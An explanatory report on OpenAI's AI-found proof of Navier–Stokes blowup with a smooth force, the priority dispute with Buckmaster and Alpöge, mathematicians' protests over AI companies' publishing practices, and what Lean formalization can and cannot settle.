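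OpenAI described how its model found the result. It gave the four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can run code and message each other. It also gave agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and proved that they can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding tool, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

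A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work alone took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. According to Live Science, the company said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

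### The work of Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working together for about a year. Buckmaster described this as a personal collaboration without any agreement with their employers. They used Anthropic's Claude and several OpenAI models, and put their drafts into Codex throughout.

They started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. The Fields medallist Terence Tao explained it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). You begin with a smooth flow and a smooth force, and add a small, fine ripple that the existing flow will amplify shortly before the blowup. You adjust the force slightly so that the new flow still obeys the equations. Then you repeat these steps without end, each time adding a much finer ripple. In the limit, the flow has a singularity.

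The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. Each new ripple adds a correction to the force, and finer ripples add corrections that vary more rapidly. For the total to be smooth, the corrections have to shrink faster than any power of their frequency grows. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained blowups for a version of the Euler equations, but their force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions.

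On 15 August 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids whose density varies slightly. They had already dealt with a simpler equation for fluid in a porous material. By 22 August they had checked the Euler proof in Lean. A language model had written the proof, and Buckmaster called the first version "the most horrendous I have ever read". They planned to spend several weeks making it readable before publishing.

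They had not solved the Millennium Prize problem, but thought they could prove a blowup for a variant of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. They had not finished checking that proof in Lean. On the night of 7 September, before OpenAI's announcement the next morning, Tao wrote that their method was very likely to extend to the full equations, and that somebody could probably do this in the near future.

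### From the rumour to the announcements

On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They decided to try their new internal model on all the open ones. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later confirmed this, saying that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

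Buckmaster also heard a version of the rumour and realised that it was probably about him. Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. On Thursday 3 September, Buckmaster emailed a prominent mathematician there. He said that the work was not an Anthropic project, and that he and Alpöge had results they were confident in and would soon post. He didn't name the equations. The mathematician replied the same day, offering him computing power and saying that any details would help the two sides avoid competing. On Friday, OpenAI asked to meet at once, but Buckmaster preferred the following week.

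OpenAI doesn't mention this exchange in its post. It says it contacted the pair after it had finished the proof and the Lean check on 6 September, but by then it had been in touch with Buckmaster for three days. The Euler agents took about 50 hours, so they could hardly have finished before Thursday. OpenAI therefore moved its agents to Navier–Stokes around the time a well-known expert on fluids told the company he had something to announce. OpenAI gives the Euler result as its reason for the move, which would have been enough on its own, but the email may also have contributed.

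On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI had its proof and wanted to arrange the release. Bubeck texted Alpöge that an internal model had solved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". He evidently thought Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved it too, because he added, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". Alpöge asked exactly which theorem OpenAI had proved, and Bubeck replied that it was a blowup with an outside force.

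Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck and the other mathematician twice that afternoon, without Alpöge. OpenAI's staff learned that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. By Buckmaster's account, the staff proposed either that the pair post their Euler result and OpenAI post Navier–Stokes the next day, or that Buckmaster alone write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He turned down both proposals and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result in the way it proposed. Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career.

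Just before midnight on Monday 7 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their three results, and Buckmaster published a four-page statement about the calls. He apologised for the quality of the papers and said that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI held a press call on Tuesday. TNW noted that, at that point, anybody could check the pair's proofs by computer but OpenAI had published nothing. OpenAI posted its paper and the Lean files later that day. The releases followed the timetable OpenAI had first proposed, but the two sides had no agreement, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers were much worse than they had intended.

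### Choosing the problem because of a rumour

Nobody disputes that a rumour prompted OpenAI's attempt, but accounts differ on how much the company knew. Buckmaster said OpenAI's staff eventually agreed that they had sent the first prompt after information about his work reached them. OpenAI said it knew only of a rumour about two Millennium Prize problems, and realised later whose work had given rise to it. According to Bubeck, Alpöge had also contacted an OpenAI employee on Wednesday 2 September, and his posts on X made the project look at least partly like Anthropic's.

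Even a vague rumour that a problem is within reach is useful. Alpöge had benefited in the same way when he tested Claude in August. This isn't improper, since mathematicians are free to work on whatever they like. But few of them can put 10,000 agents on a problem within days of hearing that a colleague is close. Because OpenAI moved so quickly, Buckmaster and Alpöge gave up the weeks they had set aside for writing.

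OpenAI also had to qualify Bubeck's remark about "very little human input". Scientific American first reported that OpenAI had finished the job with a single prompt, but on the calls Buckmaster heard that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried several approaches and set easier problems first. OpenAI confirmed in its post that its staff moved agents around and passed ideas between them. Bubeck argued that nobody on the team had research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed much to the mathematics. Both accounts can be true, since people can direct a search without knowing how to do the proof.

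### The resemblance to earlier work

When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's result involved an outside force, he called it "a bright red flag". Almost nobody else he knew was trying that approach, and he didn't think a model given only the problem statement would choose it within a few days. OpenAI replied that it had assigned every version of the problem, including the two with a force, to some of its agents.

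Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's. Both use a flow that amplifies fine ripples, and both need a smooth force. However, the ripples play different roles. In a short Mastodon post, Tao (2026) wrote that in the method from Madrid there is "barely any feedback" from the ripples to the larger flow. The ripples themselves take over and produce the singularity. In OpenAI's proof, the large vortex blows up, and feedback from the ripples supplies the momentum it would otherwise lack. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai, who have studied the proof more closely than most, describe the same difference in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

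The likeness may be greater in OpenAI's solution of the Euler problem, although Bubeck told reporters that the model had found it by totally different means. The theorem is different, because OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* does without the outside force that Buckmaster and Alpöge needed. But the model also built its solution by adding localised oscillations and corrections to earlier flows, according to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), an October paper on related equations. This is broadly the layering idea of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI gave the Euler result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

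None of this suggests that the model had seen private drafts. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The model could have reached similar ideas from the published papers, without help from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

There was a strong case for citing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but OpenAI at first failed to do so. The 8 September version of the Navier–Stokes paper runs to more than 160 pages and has 16 references, none of them to their work. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster had written that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI soon revised the paper. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published on 10 September, already refers to papers by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their colleague Zheng in the paper's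 reference list. Mathematicians had complained about the same kind of omission in May and August. OpenAI could easily have avoided this one, since it knew before publishing that Buckmaster's work existed and could have asked him what it built on.

The only author on the paper was "OpenAI". An anonymous Belgian mathematician objected to this in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay on the website of the Belgian Mathematical Society. Readers cannot tell from a single corporate name where the strategy came from, what the staff contributed and what the agents did by themselves.

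### Private chats

Buckmaster's most serious question was whether the model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He said OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but they didn't answer when he asked about training. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it said it could not "rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on high-security computers without live access to the web. Smithsonian Magazine reported a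 stronger denial from OpenAI, which covered two months of Buckmaster's Codex prompts and also ruled out an influence through training.

The pair had their Euler proof on 15 August, and OpenAI began training its model on 28 August, so the pair's work could have influenced the model. But the differences between the proofs are evidence against direct copying, and the published papers are enough to explain the similarities. A subtler influence, such as the model becoming slightly better at this kind of problem by training on conversations about it, would not be detectable from the proof.

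TNW listed the facts that could settle the matter: which OpenAI products and plans the pair had used, whether those plans let the company train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. OpenAI holds most of this evidence, and no public investigation appears to have examined it. I think copying is unlikely, but the doubt is bad for OpenAI either way. Mathematicians who use its tools show their unfinished ideas to a company that may be working on the same problem, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the question of whether they can trust it.

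### The offer of credit

Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship", and that Bubeck complained about Alpöge working at Anthropic. Bubeck replied on X that he had "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from a paper about Alpöge's own work. He agreed that he had said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", but said they were discussing having Buckmaster as lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. He said he thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

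In both accounts, OpenAI offered Buckmaster a Navier–Stokes paper without Alpöge as an author. Buckmaster doesn't say in the statement that OpenAI wanted Alpöge's name off the Euler paper. So OpenAI did set a condition on Alpöge's authorship, but it probably applied only to the write-up of OpenAI's own proof.

The offer was still strange, because Buckmaster had not seen the proof, and accepting would have meant presenting a company's result under his own name and leaving out the person he had worked with for a year. Altman said OpenAI had also offered to suggest that the pair receive the prize. That was generous, but the pair had not proved the theorem, and it was not up to OpenAI to decide who deserved the credit.

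Bubeck said he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had admitted to using Anthropic's internal models on their Euler proof and Alpöge refused to join any of the calls. He had also considered letting the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to give a competitor's employee access to it. Buckmaster insisted that neither employer had any official involvement.

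Both sides agree that Bubeck made the remark about Buckmaster's career. Buckmaster took it as a threat. Bubeck said he had been responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press and had withdrawn the remark immediately. He deeply apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words". Altman wrote that Bubeck and his colleagues had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". TNW could not verify either side's version of the calls.

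OpenAI settled one question of priority by recognising that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, while keeping the credit for Navier–Stokes. The wider complaint about how companies treat mathematicians continued, and the Fields medallists published their letter three days after the announcement.

### The status of the proof

The Lean files were public from the first day, as TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported. People still had to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the Clay Institute's, and to understand why the proof works.

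Lei and Ren took on the second task. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) appeared in September and covered the vortex, while Part II covered the pulses. They described the two papers as a readable account of OpenAI's proof and claimed no original mathematics. On 27 November they went further with *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which proves the theorem from the beginning. It removes several stages from the construction of the vortex and replaces the long series of pulse corrections in OpenAI's model with equations that determine the corrections together. Equivalent accounts of Perelman's proof took more than three years.

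Other mathematicians were using the result within weeks. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, published in September, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) used OpenAI's solution to show that there is a blowup close to any given smooth flow, with the same starting velocity. The forces that cause a blowup are, in a suitable mathematical sense, arbitrarily close to forces that do not.

OpenAI had left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that it can. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) notes that Claude produced the proof under their guidance. Tao outlined the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge first computed an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller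 and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof has a Lean formalization, though Tao said that the paper still needed proper rewriting.

This result is stronger than OpenAI's in the most important respect, because it disproves statement A. It also proves C, because C allows the force to be zero. OpenAI was the first to solve the problem as the Clay Institute had posed it, and Buckmaster and Alpöge answered the more natural question ten weeks later.

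OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Clay Institute's $1 million prize, and the institute doesn't take direct submissions anyway. Under its rules, a solution must normally appear in a refereed journal or an equivalent outlet. The institute considers an award only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the result, so it cannot award the prize for either proof before the autumn of 2028.

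## What did mathematicians ask AI companies to stop doing?

Mathematicians asked AI companies to stop using famous problems to show off their models, and to stop announcing solutions before anyone had written them up properly and credited the people whose ideas the solutions used. They had been objecting to these practices for months before the Navier–Stokes quarrel, which concerned a single result. They made their case in two public statements, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 and the Fields medallists' letter of 11 September, neither of which asked the companies to give up mathematics.

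### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, philosophers, historians and computer scientists, met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months on a statement, which Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published on 2 June as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed it. Universiteit Leiden (2026) quoted the Fields medallist Peter Scholze calling it "a wonderful declaration".

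The authors began with customs that mathematicians had mostly taken for granted. A result has particular authors, who get the credit and answer for the mistakes. Anyone with enough patience can check an argument, without secret knowledge or a company's equipment. And mathematicians choose their own questions. The authors thought AI threatened all of these customs, and made three recommendations that bear directly on OpenAI's announcements:

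- **Correctness:** The people who publish a result remain responsible for it, however much of the work a machine did. This includes the citations as well as the proof.
- **Authorship:** Credit belongs to humans, and nobody should give it to an automated system.
- **Attribution:** AI tools are bad at citing their sources, so anyone who uses them has a duty to go looking for the earlier work. If a satisfactory attribution is impossible, the paper should admit it.

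The authors also objected to companies announcing results on "market timelines", through press releases and blog posts, before other mathematicians could evaluate them. They wanted results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals and opposed training models on mathematicians' work without consent.

They said the companies were interested in mathematics partly because a computer can check a formalized proof without human help, so a company can generate vast numbers of problems and train its models on the checked answers. They also saw mathematics as good advertising. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the 16, told the news agency AFP that the main AI companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

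The Declaration had little power over the companies. It acknowledged that mathematicians had no recognised role in corporate decisions, and it addressed most of its recommendations to individual mathematicians, professional bodies and governments. A journal can refuse a paper that breaks its rules, but OpenAI was publishing on its own website. The Declaration did advise professional organisations to prepare to step in if somebody claimed a major result by unconventional means, and such a claim came within two months.

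### OpenAI's reply on authorship

OpenAI answered the Declaration on 1 August, in the post that announced its ten results. It expressed "deep respect and understanding" for the signers but rejected their principle on authorship. It argued that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that putting a person's name on a proof found entirely by a model would misrepresent what the model did and what human intellectual work is.

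Harris called this a "blatant contradiction" in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. He noted that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science research, accepts only identifiable people as authors. Each must have made a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for the work, and the ACM does not allow collective authorship. OpenAI would therefore have to name people to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal. Another of the Declaration's authors complained to Harris that OpenAI's team was cleverly taking "all responsibility and no credit".

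OpenAI had a reasonable point. Somebody who signs a proof that a model found is claiming work they didn't do, and under the ACM's rules a proof to which nobody made an intellectual contribution could have no author. Harris had described the Declaration's position on authorship as political, not as a logical consequence of the concept of an author. But the Declaration also concerns accountability, and a company can provide that without pretending that its staff found the proof. It could state that a model produced the proof and name the people who have checked it and will answer questions about it.

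OpenAI also accepted less responsibility than the Declaration called for. The company vouched that the proofs were correct but did not mention the citations. The later complaints about sphere packing and sofic groups concerned earlier work that OpenAI had not adequately credited.

### Why a hard theorem used to mean so much

Terence Tao gave the clearest account of what AI had changed, in a July talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* summarises the talk. Tao divided problem solving into stages. Somebody finds and verifies a proof, and then people have to evaluate it and explain it well enough for others to follow. If they find it valuable, they use it in their own work. The best results eventually reach textbooks, where engineers and physicists can find them.

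Tao said that AI is good at the early stages but can produce a 100,000-line proof that nobody understands, including the people who wrote the prompts. Mathematicians had seldom worried about proofs that nobody understood, because a person could hardly prove a very hard theorem without thinking deeply about it. They could take the theorem as a sign of that thinking and "let the outcomes speak for themselves", as Tao put it, until somebody found a way to automate the outcomes without the thinking.

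Similarly, a high exam mark is good evidence that a student knows the subject, unless the student got the answers in advance. In that case the answers are still correct, but the examiner can't use them to judge what the student knows.

Tao had been one of the best-known enthusiasts for AI in mathematics, and OpenAI had published a promotional video with him in late May. By the summer he was telling New Scientist, in an interview quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, that mathematicians had to "organise, become activists, get a little political". He wanted them to overhaul the culture of their field by the end of the year. The day after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, he called the video "that infamous advertisement". Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao thought the situation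 had got much worse since then, as the companies raced to build powerful autonomous systems whether or not society would benefit.

### The medallists' argument

Two days later Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published their letter. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, reproduced the text on his blog and explained that it had grown out of a week of discussions. The medallists regretted that they had no time to consult widely, as the Leiden group had done, but thought the matter too urgent to wait. They did not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes by name. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

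1. AI models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics.
2. Solving problems is a "tool and proxy" for the main goal of mathematics, which is understanding.
3. Companies that solve famous problems as a benchmark, meaning a test of their models, are pursuing the proxy and may lose sight of the goal.
4. Producing solutions this way, faster and faster, harms the people and habits that turn solutions into understanding.

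The medallists concluded that the goals of the companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned".

The medallists opened by accepting that the models could do what the companies claimed, and they agreed that AI could enhance and speed up genuine mathematical study. This was a real change since June, when one of the Leiden recommendations to governments was headed "Don't believe the hype". OpenAI's later results have strengthened the medallists' premise.

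### Whether solutions are a proxy

The medallists described famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses". A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which others would discuss and simplify for years. For example, Maryna Viazovska, one of the signers, solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions with a new kind of function, and mathematicians soon extended the method to 24 dimensions.

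Even before AI, mathematicians sometimes had a proof without understanding why the result was true, though AI has made this much more common. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the theorem but felt that they had learned little about why it was true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

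Timothy Gowers thought the letter's main mistake was to rank understanding above solving problems. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) described a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who value understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who work on problems in order to understand. He put himself in the large group for whom understanding isn't the main priority, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He did agree with the medallists that mathematics faced a crisis. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free early access to models but had never paid him.

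Daniel Litt likewise found no consensus about what mathematicians are trying to do, but in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) he argues that proving theorems cannot be the whole aim. A computer could derive theorems from the axioms forever, regardless of what they mean, and nobody would think it had made mathematicians unnecessary. Even a much better machine, which chose interesting questions and wrote beautiful explanations, would not by itself make people understand the answers.

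Gowers makes a good objection to the letter's wording, but most of the argument still holds. The medallists needed only the weaker claim that many mathematicians value understanding and that a solution no longer guarantees it, and Gowers could accept both parts.

Nguyen argued that solutions are valuable in themselves. If mathematics is worth doing partly to discover what is true, he said, people should welcome a machine that finds and confirms truths. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. He compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once required enormous ingenuity but can now be done with a satellite receiver.

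This is right for anyone who needs a particular fact. A cryptographer who wants to know whether a code is secure can use a correct theorem without caring how somebody found it. But much of what mathematicians want is understanding, while few sailors wanted to understand longitude. They wanted to know where they were. Tao's point about textbooks also limits the comparison, because he thinks the most valuable applications come only after people have explained a result and fitted it into a larger theory.

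### Whether the benchmark does harm

The medallists wrote that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. This is the best-supported part of their argument, and even critics of the protest agree with it. In the cheerful essay *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026), a number theorist at the University of Chicago, credits OpenAI's October papers with "tremendous ideas" but says that they are "atrociously written", that they violate the field's expectations on attribution and that some were wrong.

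A benchmark encourages this because it rewards a company for the first correct answer. Good writing and careful citation come later and get little press coverage. A company can also choose problems because they are famous or because its model is likely to solve them, even if mathematicians might think other questions are more important.

Mathematicians helped to create these incentives. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, pointed out that universities had spent decades judging people by their lists of papers. He thought it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Gans (2026) noted in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium Prize problems and offered prizes for them. Doğan also saw no reason to expect the companies to share mathematicians'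 goals, since corporations have commercial aims.

These objections are reasons to blame others as well, but they don't remove the harm. A university that counts papers creates a bad incentive, but until recently a mathematician still had to understand something to produce a paper.

The medallists' larger fear was that mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". Supervisors give students problems partly to develop their skills, and mathematicians share ideas through talks and conversation. If AI solves problems faster than people can absorb the answers, both the training and the sharing of ideas might break down.

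Gowers's boyhood suggests that people can learn from working on a problem that has already been solved. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes, which Leonhard Euler had settled over 200 years earlier. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. He told the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from struggling with problems. But a doctoral student needs new results to get a job, and working on a problem that a model has already solved won't produce them.

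The evidence by early December was mixed. Mathematicians had simplified and extended several of OpenAI's proofs within weeks, including the one for Navier–Stokes, so AI results can give them new ideas. It was too early to know what would happen to students. The medallists' claim, which they qualified with "could", remains a plausible prediction.

### What the letter asked for

The medallists ended their September letter by calling on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues "urgently". They also wrote that mathematics would have to adapt, but that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control the technology. They set no rules for companies, such as a minimum delay before an announcement or a standard for citations. The Leiden authors had been much more specific. A company that wanted to comply with the letter would have had to work out what to change or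 ask someone.

The medallists also didn't ask companies to keep solutions secret. That would have been worse than publishing them badly, because people would have gone on spending years on problems a company had already solved, and nobody outside it could have learned from the proofs. Waiting a few weeks to improve a paper and find its sources would do far less harm, especially if the company told the relevant specialists in the meantime.

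Several mathematicians thought their colleagues should concentrate on changing their own institutions. Litt argued that the basic problem was the technology, not the companies' behavior, so any plan had to work even if the companies never improved. Calegari said that mathematicians have far more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, asked what should replace the proof as a proxy. His *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit traditionally given for proving an open problem.

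His proposal would reward work that the October papers badly needed. The proposal may not stay useful for long, because models could learn to write good explanations too. Litt warned against building careers around whatever AI currently does poorly, since models improve much faster than universities change.

### Who signed

The 25 original signers, who invited others to add their names, included Pierre Deligne, who won the Fields Medal in 1978, and Yu Deng, who won it in July 2026. Doğan counted more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September, and Hairer put the number at nearly 8,000 on 22 September. The Leiden Declaration had attracted fewer, with 4,443 names on an undated list on its website. Mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics in the same week as the letter. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early signer, told Howlett that the existing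 relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted".

Martin Hairer was one of the letter's original 25 signatories, and ten days later he was a member of AGMAI. A press report that named Camillo De Lellis as the only AGMAI member to have signed is therefore wrong. De Lellis was not among the 25, so he could only have signed later, with the thousands of others. Hairer saw no conflict between protesting and advising. The letter called on the companies to act, and he thought it would be hypocritical to "chicken out" at the first chance to talk to them.

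## What can a computer-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

By September 2026 OpenAI had published formalizations of its ten August results and of the Navier–Stokes theorem, so anyone who doubted the proofs could check their logic by computer. But the medallists' letter was about haste, missing citations and solutions that nobody had absorbed, and a computer check helps with none of these. It can also leave some doubt about which question a proof has answered.

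### How formalization works

Thomas Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but in practice it has so many steps that software is needed. Mathematicians have formalized proofs of the four-colour theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture, Hales's own theorem about the densest way to pack equal balls.

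Lean is the most popular language for this work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics. The short example below, which doesn't need Mathlib, proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k

theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
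    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨i + j, by omega⟩
```

The line starting with `def` defines a natural number *n* (0, 1, 2 and so on) to be even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some natural number *k*. The word `Prop` marks "*n* is even" as a statement, which can be true or false.

The two lines starting with `theorem` give the statement. For all natural numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* is even (assumption `ha`) and *b* is even (assumption `hb`), then *a* + *b* is even. The word `by` begins the proof.

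The line `obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := ha` uses the assumption about *a* to get a number *i* with *a* = *i* + *i*, and `obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hb` does the same for *b* with a number *j*. The last line gives *i* + *j* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*, and an automatic procedure called `omega` proves the remaining equation, *a* + *b* = (*i* + *j*) + (*i* + *j*).

`omega` has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logical language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof step by step. If a bug in `omega` led to a faulty proof, the kernel would reject it, so you don't have to trust `omega`. The same goes for a proof by an AI model, however strange the model's methods.

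The kernel must start from some axioms, which it accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets you treat equivalent things as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are one fraction. `Classical.choice` lets you pick a member of any non-empty collection without giving a rule for the choice. Mathematicians use all three routinely, but a dishonest or confused author could add another axiom that asserts the theorem. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a proof not yet written. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, therefore counts a solution only if the kernel accepts it with no axioms beyond the standard three.

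A proof that passes this check is correct for the statement as written, unless the kernel itself has a flaw. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London discusses this risk in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Lean has had one "soundness bug", a flaw that could make it accept a false statement, and may have others. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel makes an undetected error much less likely. For comparison, OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

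The guarantee covers the theorem but not the paper that goes with it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, formalized in Lean. The researchers later noticed that a crucial step in the draft was wrong, even though the Lean proof had passed the computer's check. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

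In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report a similar mismatch between the Lean proof and the written proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That result concerns every possible text, and a specialist can far more easily compare one theorem with its translation. The mismatch casts no doubt on the formal theorem, but people who read the paper to learn why a fluid can blow up can't assume that Lean has checked the argument they are reading.

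### Whether the statement is the right one

If somebody had mistyped the example's definition of an even number as "there is a *k* with *n* = *k*", every number would count as even. The theorem would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it, because the check doesn't depend on what people normally mean by "even".

A proof can answer the wrong question even without a typo, as happened with Erdős problem 124. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave a Lean version of the problem to Aristotle, which solved it without help.

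The problem starts with some whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each number *d*, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 work because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers form three lists: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once.

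It is, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the lists are merged in increasing order, and let *S* be the total of the entries so far. If those entries can make every number up to *S*, then adding an entry *N* no bigger than *S* + 1 makes every number up to *S* + *N* possible. So you only have to show that *N* is never more than 1 above the total of the smaller entries, a condition known as Brown's criterion. The powers of *d* below *N* add up to at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding this over every chosen *d* gives at least *N* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1.

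This works because each list includes the number 1. Without the 1s, each list's total drops by 1, so for 3, 4 and 7 the guarantee falls from *N* − 1 to *N* − 4 and the argument fails. Thomas Bloom explained in Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős and three colleagues posed this harder version in 1996. Aristotle solved the easier version, which Erdős posed the next year in two obscure collections, possibly by mistake. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis" and that nobody noticed until Alexeev tried Aristotle. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate theorems.

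Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one for his site.

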